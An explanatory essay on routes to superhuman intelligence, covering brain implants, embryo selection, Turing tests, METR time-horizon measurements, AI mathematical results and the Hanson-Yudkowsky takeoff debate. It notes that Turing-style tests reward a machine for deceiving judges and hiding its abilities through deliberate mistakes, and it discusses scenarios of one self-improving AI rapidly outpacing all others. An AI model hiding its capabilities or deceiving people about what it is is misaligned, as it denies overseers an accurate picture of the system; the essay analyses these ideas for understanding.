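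A brain-computer interface bypasses the hands and voice, which are among what Engelbart called a person's "limited motor channels". When a neuron fires, it produces a voltage spike lasting about a thousandth of a second, and an electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimeter can detect it. Most of the implants then work in three steps:

1. A chip counts the spikes at each electrode over intervals of a few hundredths of a second.
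2. The user attempts movements or words that the researchers have chosen, so that software can learn which pattern of counts goes with which attempt.
3. The software decodes new attempts. A simple cursor decoder multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a speed and direction. A speech decoder estimates which sound the user is trying to make, and a language model assembles the sounds into likely words.

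Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, uses a robot to insert 64 threads, each thinner than a hair (Forlini, 2026, *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*). The threads carry 1,024 electrodes, but Musk said in August 2024 that 10 to 15 percent of them picked up usable signals in the first patient and about 400 did in the second (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). Signals also drift, so users have to recalibrate. After Neuralink trained a model on 50,000 hours of recordings, some users could cut recalibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week (Jin, 2026, *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*).

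Synchron's rival device, the Stentrode, goes in through a blood vessel, so surgeons do not have to open the skull. It has only 16 electrodes and records much less detail. The best results for speech come from the University of California, Davis. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casey Harrell, a man with the paralyzing disease ALS, received four arrays there with 256 electrodes in all. The table shows where these systems stood in late 2026.

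| System | People implanted | Electrodes | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | more than 30 | 1,024 | 11.32 bits per second, moving a cursor |
| Synchron | 15 | 16 | – |
| UC Davis (Harrell) | 1 | 256 | 56 words per minute, attempting speech |

The Neuralink count comes from Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. American regulators have allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device, but nobody can yet buy these implants in the United States.

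A cursor's data rate depends on how many targets the user can choose from and how quickly the user hits them. On a grid of 35 by 35 squares, each correct click carries about 10 bits, so the implant's 11.32 bits per second means slightly more than one correct click a second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which relays Neuralink's figures, reports that people using an ordinary mouse manage 8 to 10 bits per second, so the implant has reached the speed of a mouse.

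Speech implants have recently improved more in accuracy than in speed. The first one to work in a person who could not speak had a vocabulary of 50 words in 2021. Two years later, vocabulary had reached 125,000 words, but about a quarter of the words came out wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*. A Stanford implant from that period produced 62 words per minute, slightly faster than Harrell's. Harrell's gets fewer than one word in a hundred wrong in controlled tests, and he rated 92 percent of his sentences at home as accurate or mostly correct, according to UC Davis Health (2026).

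Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behavior carries only about 10 bits of information per second. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries about one bit of new information. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for speech, video games and memory contests, although the senses take in about a billion bits per second. By the same method, Harrell's 56 words a minute come to nearly 5 bits per second, a bit over a third of the rate of ordinary speech.

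Other ways of counting give larger numbers. *Think Fast*, from Paradromics, another implant company, puts transcribed speech at about 40 bits per second. Treating all 125,000 words as equally likely gives roughly that figure, but it ignores how predictable language is. The company also reports more than 200 bits per second for its own device, but it measured this before its human trials, by playing sounds to sheep and decoding them from the animals' brains. That shows how much information the electrodes can carry, but a person may be unable to produce deliberate messages that fast.

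Harrell's records support this. He produced close to two million words in more than 3,800 hours of use, an average of about nine a minute, although the device can produce 56. He spent some of that time listening or moving a cursor, but for most of it the connection was ready and he was not using it.

These devices greatly help people who cannot move or speak. Harrell uses his at home almost every day and works full time. Other people have gained almost nothing so far, and the surgery carries risks. Musk suggested in 2024 that implants might reach a megabit per second in five years, nearly 90,000 times Neuralink's current record. Meta has avoided surgery by decoding sentences from the brain activity of nine volunteers as they typed on a keyboard, but they had to sit in a large magnetic brain scanner.

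### Kurzweil's nanobots

Kurzweil makes a far more ambitious prediction, that tiny robots in the brain will link it to remote computers in the 2030s. He told an audience in 2014 that nanotechnology could "connect our neocortex to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud". The neocortex is the brain's outer layer, which does much of its thinking. The quotation appears in a press release from Subsense (2026), a California company that Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026.

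Subsense wants people to inhale magnetic nanoparticles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then steer the particles to chosen areas of the brain, where they would stimulate neurons or help read neural activity. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company is still experimenting on mice and that the cap it displayed was a non-working mock-up. The particles are much simpler than nanobots, since they have no computer or motor of their own.

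Neuralink took about ten years to go from its founding to a pivotal trial, using electrodes that scientists already understood well. At the same pace, Subsense, founded about four years ago, would start a pivotal trial around 2032, and that trial would test a medical treatment. A link to the whole neocortex is much further away, because the neocortex has about 16 billion neurons, or roughly 16 million for each of Neuralink's electrodes. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Going from Neuralink's electrode count to every neuron would take 24 doublings, or about 170 years at that rate. If the number doubled every year, it would take 24 years. A useful link might not need every neuron, but Kurzweil's date still looks at least decades too early.

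In September 2026, Kurzweil still expected that merging with machines would increase human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. No existing device has been shown to increase a healthy person's general intelligence.

### Choosing embryos

Biological enhancement starts before birth. Couples who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) often produce several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of each one and combine thousands of small statistical effects into a score that predicts a trait such as IQ, and the parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the gain in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Their calculation amounts to

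gain = i × s

Here s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the couple's embryos, and i is how many standard deviations above average the best of them is likely to be. For ten embryos, i is 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom set s at 7.5 points, so choosing the best of ten would add 11.5 points.

That value of s assumes a very good predictor. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and about half of the genetic variation in a population is found among siblings. If a score explains a share R of the variation in IQ, then

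s = 15 × √(R/2)

which gives 7.5 when R is 50 percent. In 2018 a genetic study of 1.1 million people, by James Lee and colleagues, produced scores that explained only 7 to 10 percent of the variation in cognitive tests. At 10 percent, s falls to 3.4 points and the gain from ten embryos to 5.2.

| Embryos to choose from | R = 50% | R = 10% | R = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.9 | 1.3 |
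| 10 | 11.5 points | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 8.4 | 5.9 |

The 5 percent column may be closer to the truth for many couples. Scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because they partly reflect the family's circumstances. They also work less well for people without European ancestry, on whom researchers have much less data. Many couples have fewer than ten healthy embryos, and not every transfer leads to a birth. A better predictor would help, and at least one company has advertised a gain of more than six points, but a realistic gain using the published scores is two to five.

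A small gain in average IQ can greatly increase the share of very gifted people. Five extra points would nearly triple the share of children with an IQ above 145. But IVF accounts for only about 2.5 percent of American births, so even if every couple using it selected embryos this way, the country would gain only about 5 percent more people with an IQ above 145.

Embryo selection takes a generation to have an effect. A child from an embryo chosen today would be born in 2027 and turn 25 in 2052, seven years after Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. Shulman and Bostrom considered a faster method, in which scientists would grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, use them to make new embryos, and repeat. They thought five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add up to 65 IQ points. Scientists have grown working eggs from stem cells in mice. If the method became safe for people,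 several generations of selection would take only a few years, but the resulting child would still have to grow up.

### Merging to keep pace

Musk argued in 2017 that people would need to connect their brains to technology or risk becoming useless, "or like a pet" (Forlini). Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has also talked about people eventually merging with machines. Kahn (2026) writes in *Welcome to the singularity* that both men see this as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines.

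Musk wants implants to speed up human communication. In the podcast he said that an AI could communicate at terabits per second while people manage only bits, so for the AI a conversation would be "like talking to a tree". But if Zheng and Meister are right, the brain is the slow part. Suppose a person spends 90 seconds thinking about a decision and 10 seconds typing it. Even an instant connection would save only the 10 seconds, unless the AI or the implant took over some of the thinking. Similarly, the share of Licklider's time that went to clerical work limited how much time a computer could save him by doing that work.

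Reading is no easier to speed up. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers written by an AI model, and Kahn reports that people may need months or years to understand the proofs. Mathematicians can already see the text, so sending it straight to their brains would not help much.

Musk partly answers this by pointing out that much of the brain's work goes into compressing ideas into a few words, which a direct link might avoid. If so, behavior could understate how fast people think. But he also concedes that compression may help people find what matters, and that a faster link would probably make them more verbose.

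Kurzweil's version avoids the objection because his synthetic neocortex would do some of the thinking. The machine part can then grow while the biological part stays the same. If the two start out equal and the machine part doubles every two years, the biological part supplies about a thousandth of the total after twenty years. The combined mind would keep pace, but it would be almost entirely machine, and whether the person would survive the change is a separate question. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil describes AI as "a way of us expanding who we are". By that definition humanity keeps up automatically, without implants, but individuals gain no control over anything.

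The most promising role for the biological part is to decide what the machine should do. Musk suggests that people could remain a "source of will", much as the older parts of the brain supply desires that the cleverer cortex works to satisfy. People could fill this role without thinking quickly, provided the machine does what they want. If developers can build such a machine, a keyboard may be enough to instruct it.

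An implant might still help people express wishes that they cannot put into words. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, told Forlini that future devices could detect what users want before the users know it themselves, and perhaps order food for them. That would give a machine better information about its user, but the user would find it harder to tell whether they or the machine had made a decision.

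## Machines that match human intelligence: the tests and the results

Good's intelligence explosion needs a machine that can do a designer's work, whether or not it is connected to a human brain. Such a machine's arrival is hard to date because machines don't gain abilities in the order people do. Calculators beat everyone at arithmetic decades before any program could hold a conversation. In 2025, AI systems matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still had trouble navigating a computer screen.

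The date when machines reach human level depends on whether that means doing most mental work as well as a typical person or doing every mental task at least as well as people do. The first machine to meet the second standard would already be far better than people at nearly every task, so the third stage would hardly be distinct from superintelligence.

### Passing for human

In a 1950 paper, Turing proposed a test for machine intelligence instead of defining intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human. If judges can't reliably pick out the machine, it has shown intelligence. Turing adapted the test from a parlor game about telling men from women. He left most of the details open, but he predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

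Kurzweil and Kapor needed exact rules, because they were betting $20,000 on whether a computer would pass by the end of 2029. Kapor argued that much of what people know comes from having a body and living among others, and that a machine could not pick it up by reading. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the terms. Each man names one member of a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee then picks three judges and three human competitors. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text for two hours each, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to meet two conditions:

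- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the people.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much shorter test. Students and paid online volunteers chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI model at the same time, then chose which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen had told both models to play a shy young person who used slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 dropped to 36 percent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23 percent.

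| | Turing's prediction | Jones and Bergen | The bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 5 minutes | 5 minutes, shared between two candidates | 2 hours per candidate |
| Judges | average people | students and online volunteers | three people the committee picks |
| Human competitors | one | one | three |
| To pass | judges right at most 70% of the time | judges choose the machine about half the time or more | fool two judges of three and match two people of three |

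GPT-4.5 easily met Turing's standard, which also counts against Kapor's argument, since the model had learned mostly by reading. But the bet is much harder to win. Its interviews last two hours, so a judge can return to an earlier answer to look for contradictions, or teach the candidate a new game and see how quickly it learns. The committee can also choose judges who know how chatbots tend to fail. Kurzweil wants a demanding test. When supporters of the chatbot Eugene Goostman announced in 2014 that it had passed, he found it lacking and posted a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

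The bet also depends partly on luck. If the judges can't tell the candidates apart and each picks one of the four at random as the machine, the computer meets the first condition 84 percent of the time, but its chance of meeting the second is only somewhat better than even. The rules require at least three such trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass.

All versions of the Turing test reward deception. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and a model that can prove new theorems would now have to hide that ability too. A machine that does a person's work well could still fail the test because it is poor at imitating a person.

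### How long a task a machine can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, tests work more directly. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
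2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the human time, which comes to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80 percent success is h × 4^(−1/β), which can be far shorter than h. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon is about 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon is about one hour.

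A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

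The table's figures for o1 and GPT-5 come from the newsletter Understanding AI. Those for the two Opus models come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
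| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, 2025) found that the length of tasks AI can finish, measured by how long they take a person, had doubled about every seven months for six years, or slightly more than tripled each year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

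The measure works badly at the top of its range. METR can estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time only if the agent fails plenty of tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. Once a model solves most of those 31, the length at which it would fail half the time is longer than nearly all the tasks in the collection. METR therefore warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The upper end of the interval for Mythos Preview is 6.5 times the lower end, a gap equal to about ten months of progress at the recent rate.

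Longer tasks help, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added some in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because timing people on a task that takes a month means paying several experts for a month each, and some of them will not finish.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in those times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

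Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The rise from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly in the easier range, so it probably looks more impressive than it was.

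### Theorems in 2026

A horizon cannot be measured on an open problem in mathematics, because it compares a machine with people who have already done the task. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

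On October 6 OpenAI released a model's results on 372 open problems. The model fully solved 63 percent of them and settled special cases of another 27 percent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each problem took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6 percent of the total. No mathematician could come close to that across so many fields, but the model still failed on most of the problems.

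According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 using internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

djbinder also ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The ranking favors famous problems, which AI companies have the most reason to attack. But famous problems are also the ones on which the most people have already failed.

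Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in djbinder's top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against some skeptics' suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can come from a long search without much insight. Some of the AI proofs also combined distant fields. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favorite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the trick had turned up in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. Mathematicians do much of their work by finding new uses for existing tricks, as the model did with Sauer's.

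These results show that machines are now better than people at finding proofs of statements that someone has already written down. Mathematicians also decide which statements are worth proving and invent the concepts needed to state them. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson expects that people who understood the new ideas could use them for many new purposes, some of them practical. People still have to do the work of understanding and applying these ideas, unless they hand that to AI as well.

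### Work without an answer key

Mathematics suits the way developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and a program adjusts the model according to whether the attempt succeeded. Software can check a formal proof or run code, so a model can practice millions of times. Nobody can check the choice of a research direction that way, because success is hard to define and may take years to appear.

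METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged whether they would use them. The staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models are improving. A year earlier METR had rated their test designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

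Tests on everyday office work gave a similar result. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capability, real tasks from its staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data that OpenAI and Google had published to estimate the time horizon on real work at 80 percent success. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Projections from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

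Naam's comparison shows that METR's horizons don't measure the length of job an office can hand over to an AI. It is weaker evidence that progress on real work is slow, because employees probably give better models harder tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. METR's human testers also start with no background knowledge of a project, like new hires, whereas a company compares its AI with people who know the work well.

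The gap is even wider for some visual and physical tasks. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### Searle and Penrose

Two philosophical arguments are meant to show that no program could match a human mind. The American philosopher John Searle published the first in 1980. He imagined sitting in a room, receiving questions in Chinese and following a rule book to write replies. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer also only manipulates symbols by rules, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

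Critics answered that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorize the rule book, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word. The critics can respond that a second mind would then be running inside his, but neither side has found a way to test this.

The dispute hardly matters for capability, because Searle grants that the replies are perfect. If he is right, a machine could design its successor and start Good's loop without understanding anything. A related objection, which can be tested, is that a program that only shuffles symbols will fail on problems unlike those it has seen. The results of 2026 are strong evidence against this in mathematics, since nobody had published solutions for the models to copy.

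Roger Penrose, a British mathematical physicist, did make a claim about capability. In books published in 1989 and 1994, he argued from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931:

1. Suppose a program captures everything a mathematician can recognize as true.
2. If the program is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, Gödel's method produces a true statement about arithmetic that the program can't prove.
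3. The mathematician can see that this statement is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something the program can't, and the same goes for any other program.

The third step is the weak one, because Gödel's statement is true only if the program is consistent, and a mathematician may have no way of knowing that about a program complicated enough to match a human mind. The mathematician can safely say only that the statement is true if the program is consistent, and the program can prove that conditional claim too. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so a program that matches one might be inconsistent.

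Even if Penrose were right, his argument would rule out very little. A program that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually reach any theorem that follows from the usual axioms, though it would be hopelessly slow. People's special insight could matter only in deciding which new axioms to trust, and designing better computers doesn't depend on that.

### How the expected date has moved

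In surveys of AI researchers, the predicted date for machines matching human intelligence has not steadily moved earlier. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first survey in the table, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues ran the other three.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

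The standard in the first survey was a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Grace's team used a harder standard, asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the predicted date moved 13 years earlier.

These dates deserve little trust. When Grace's team asked respondents in 2023 when machines could take over every occupation, which is nearly the same question, their answer was 2116. They also thought AI was more than a decade from solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, but it took three years.

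Specialists who follow the trend have also been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. It reached about a work week by November. Another early forecast, *METR Time Horizons*, gave a median estimate of three years until human-level AI, but also predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November.

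But these errors all concern work that a program can check. A machine that matches people at everything would also have to master tasks that call for judgment. METR has so few of these tasks that its researcher Matt Putz expects any trend in them to remain hard to establish.

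## 2000 to 2014: the argument over how fast machines would pull ahead

Good expected machines to pull ahead suddenly, but he never estimated how long the explosion would take or how far one machine might get ahead of the rest. From about 2000, people who took his idea seriously argued mainly over these two questions. They called the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff". If takeoff lasts a week, whoever has the first such machine could be far ahead before anyone else reacts, but if it lasts decades, rivals can catch up and governments can pass laws.

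### Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky recalls that he coined the term "seed AI" in 1998. A seed AI is the first AI that is slightly better than people at solving problems and starts Good's loop by designing better AIs.

Yudkowsky's earliest argument was about hardware. In a 1996 essay, quoted by Chalmers (2010) in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, he supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. He expected a Singularity by 2021. He later marked the essay obsolete and stopped relying on hardware trends.

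His later argument was about software. People invented farming, science and computers, but could not use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way they think. An AI could do all three, and then use its improved mind to look for further improvements. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much further improvement each round would bring.

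He calls the return k, extending his earlier comparison with nuclear fission, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same k on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of an explosion therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it returns. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of a round "generation time" and argues that most models neglect it.

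Yudkowsky describes three possible futures:

- With k below 1, the explosion fizzles. Each gain makes the next much harder, and a million machines as clever as von Neumann achieve little more than one.
- With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and no single system matters much.
- With k well above 1 and short rounds, one AI shoots past everybody.

He favored the third. He argued that an AI in a hurry would prefer quick investments, so it would rewrite its own code or rent more computers before it built a chip factory. An investment that returns a factor of 1.001 every hour compounds to a factor of about 6,300 in a year, far more than one that returns a factor of 100 once a year. He thought the AI might need anything from seconds to years to become superintelligent, and that at some point it would learn to predict the shapes of proteins and use them to build molecular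 machines.

One part of this story has already turned out differently. In 2020 AlphaFold, a specialized program from the AI company DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape. This did not require general intelligence, and it did not lead to molecular factories.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the later steps from the apelike Australopithecus to modern humans should have taken far longer than the earlier ones, but he finds no such slowdown in the fossil record. The human brain also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and it uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Natural selection would not have kept favoring larger brains, given the energy they use, if the extra size brought less and less benefit. It produced these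 gains without foresight, by keeping random changes that happened to help. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind able to improve itself, and to get better at doing so, should make similar gains much faster.

This is decent evidence against the idea that intelligence always gets exponentially harder to improve. It is much weaker evidence about minds above the human level, because evolution offers no examples of them. Good likewise had no examples of machines smarter than Newton. The comparison also overstates the role of brains. People with modern brains hunted and gathered for well over a hundred thousand years before they farmed, so much of today's gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from accumulated knowledge. An AI would start with that knowledge, but it could not repeat the gain that humans made by becoming able to accumulate it.

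Yudkowsky also argued that the self-improvement loop could start well below Good's "ultraintelligent" level, because natural selection produced humans without any ability to do computer science. But by the estimate he cites, that took 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms, and no AI project could run that many trials.

### Hanson's reply

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks, on a blog they shared, about how fast machines would pull ahead. Their posts and some later exchanges make up *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff. Hanson agreed that machines would eventually surpass people, but he doubted there would be a local explosion, in which one small team with tiny resources finds a big innovation in its AI's architecture and quickly outgrows everyone else. Muehlhauser (2016) reprints Hanson's description of this scenario in *Hanson on intelligence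 explosion, from Age of Em*.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It asks investors to fund a set of tools that will improve one another so fast that the company will soon take over the world. He expected investors to laugh at this pitch, which has the same logic as seed AI. He pointed out that Engelbart had tried something close to this, using computer tools to build better ones. Engelbart's group invented the mouse but never pulled ahead of the computer industry.

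Hanson argues that progress comes from many small innovations by many people. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that academic subjects often reduce to a few simple ideas, whereas living things and industries improve through many small changes, and he expects intelligence to resemble the latter. He explains human evolution the same way, attributing language and culture to several modest improvements to the brain. In the 2008 debate, he imagined a project that finds twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling its system's effectiveness. That would multiply the system's power by 2²⁰, or about a million, but Hanson thought it still nowhere near enough. For example, a project that started with a millionth of the world's research capacity would only have drawn level.

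Hanson compared AI with the farming and industrial revolutions, which sped up whole economies. Yudkowsky compared it with the rise of humans over other apes. *Foom Debate, Again* includes the complaint that the possible analogies are unlimited and everyone has a different one.

The two analogies differ in whether improvements spread, which people can check. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at 3, because China could cheaply import knowledge others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so they never caught up. He listed the conditions under which AI would follow each pattern, and the table compares some of them with what has happened.

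| | One project pulls ahead | Many advance together | AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | few | many | few |
| Designs | too different to trade improvements | similar enough to trade | mostly similar |
| New methods | secret | published or sold | increasingly secret, but they leak |
| Leader's advantage | grows into a gulf | stays small | usually months |

Hanson's prediction about concentration has held up better. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a comparable model and published its method. The leading systems also cost too much for a small team with few resources to train, at least for now. Developers still spend weeks or months training each new model, so one round of reinvestment is far too slow for a takeoff in days.

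Yudkowsky has been closer to right than Hanson about the power of simple, general methods. In 2008 Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand, because he thought AI mainly lacked knowledge. The transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017, instead acquired its knowledge by training on text, and this one design came to dominate AI work in translation, conversation, programming and mathematical proof. But Yudkowsky had expected the big gains to come from insight into architecture, and much of the progress came from running similar networks on far more computers.

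The debate was mostly about what happens once AI can do its developers' work, so the most important evidence may not exist yet. Yudkowsky moved somewhat toward Hanson's view after seeing how fast chess programs improved once programmers shared their code.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers set out to show exactly what an opponent of the intelligence explosion has to deny. His argument has three premises:

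1. There will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

It follows that there will be AI++, or superintelligence. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Every premise is also conditional on the absence of "defeaters", which are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

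He gives two reasons to believe the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one. Evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should produce it faster.

The second premise depends on whether the method that produces AI is "extendible", meaning that it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain may not be either, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. This premise has held up well. In mathematics, AI built with the same broad methods went from proving stated theorems at the level of talented students to doing so better than professionals,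 with no sign of a barrier in between.

The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let G stand for the relevant ability and δ for the factor by which the first AI+ exceeds its makers. Then

G(next machine) ≥ δ × G(this machine), with δ > 1

After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times its starting value. If the thesis fails and the gains keep shrinking, the sequence can stall, as it could in Good's version.

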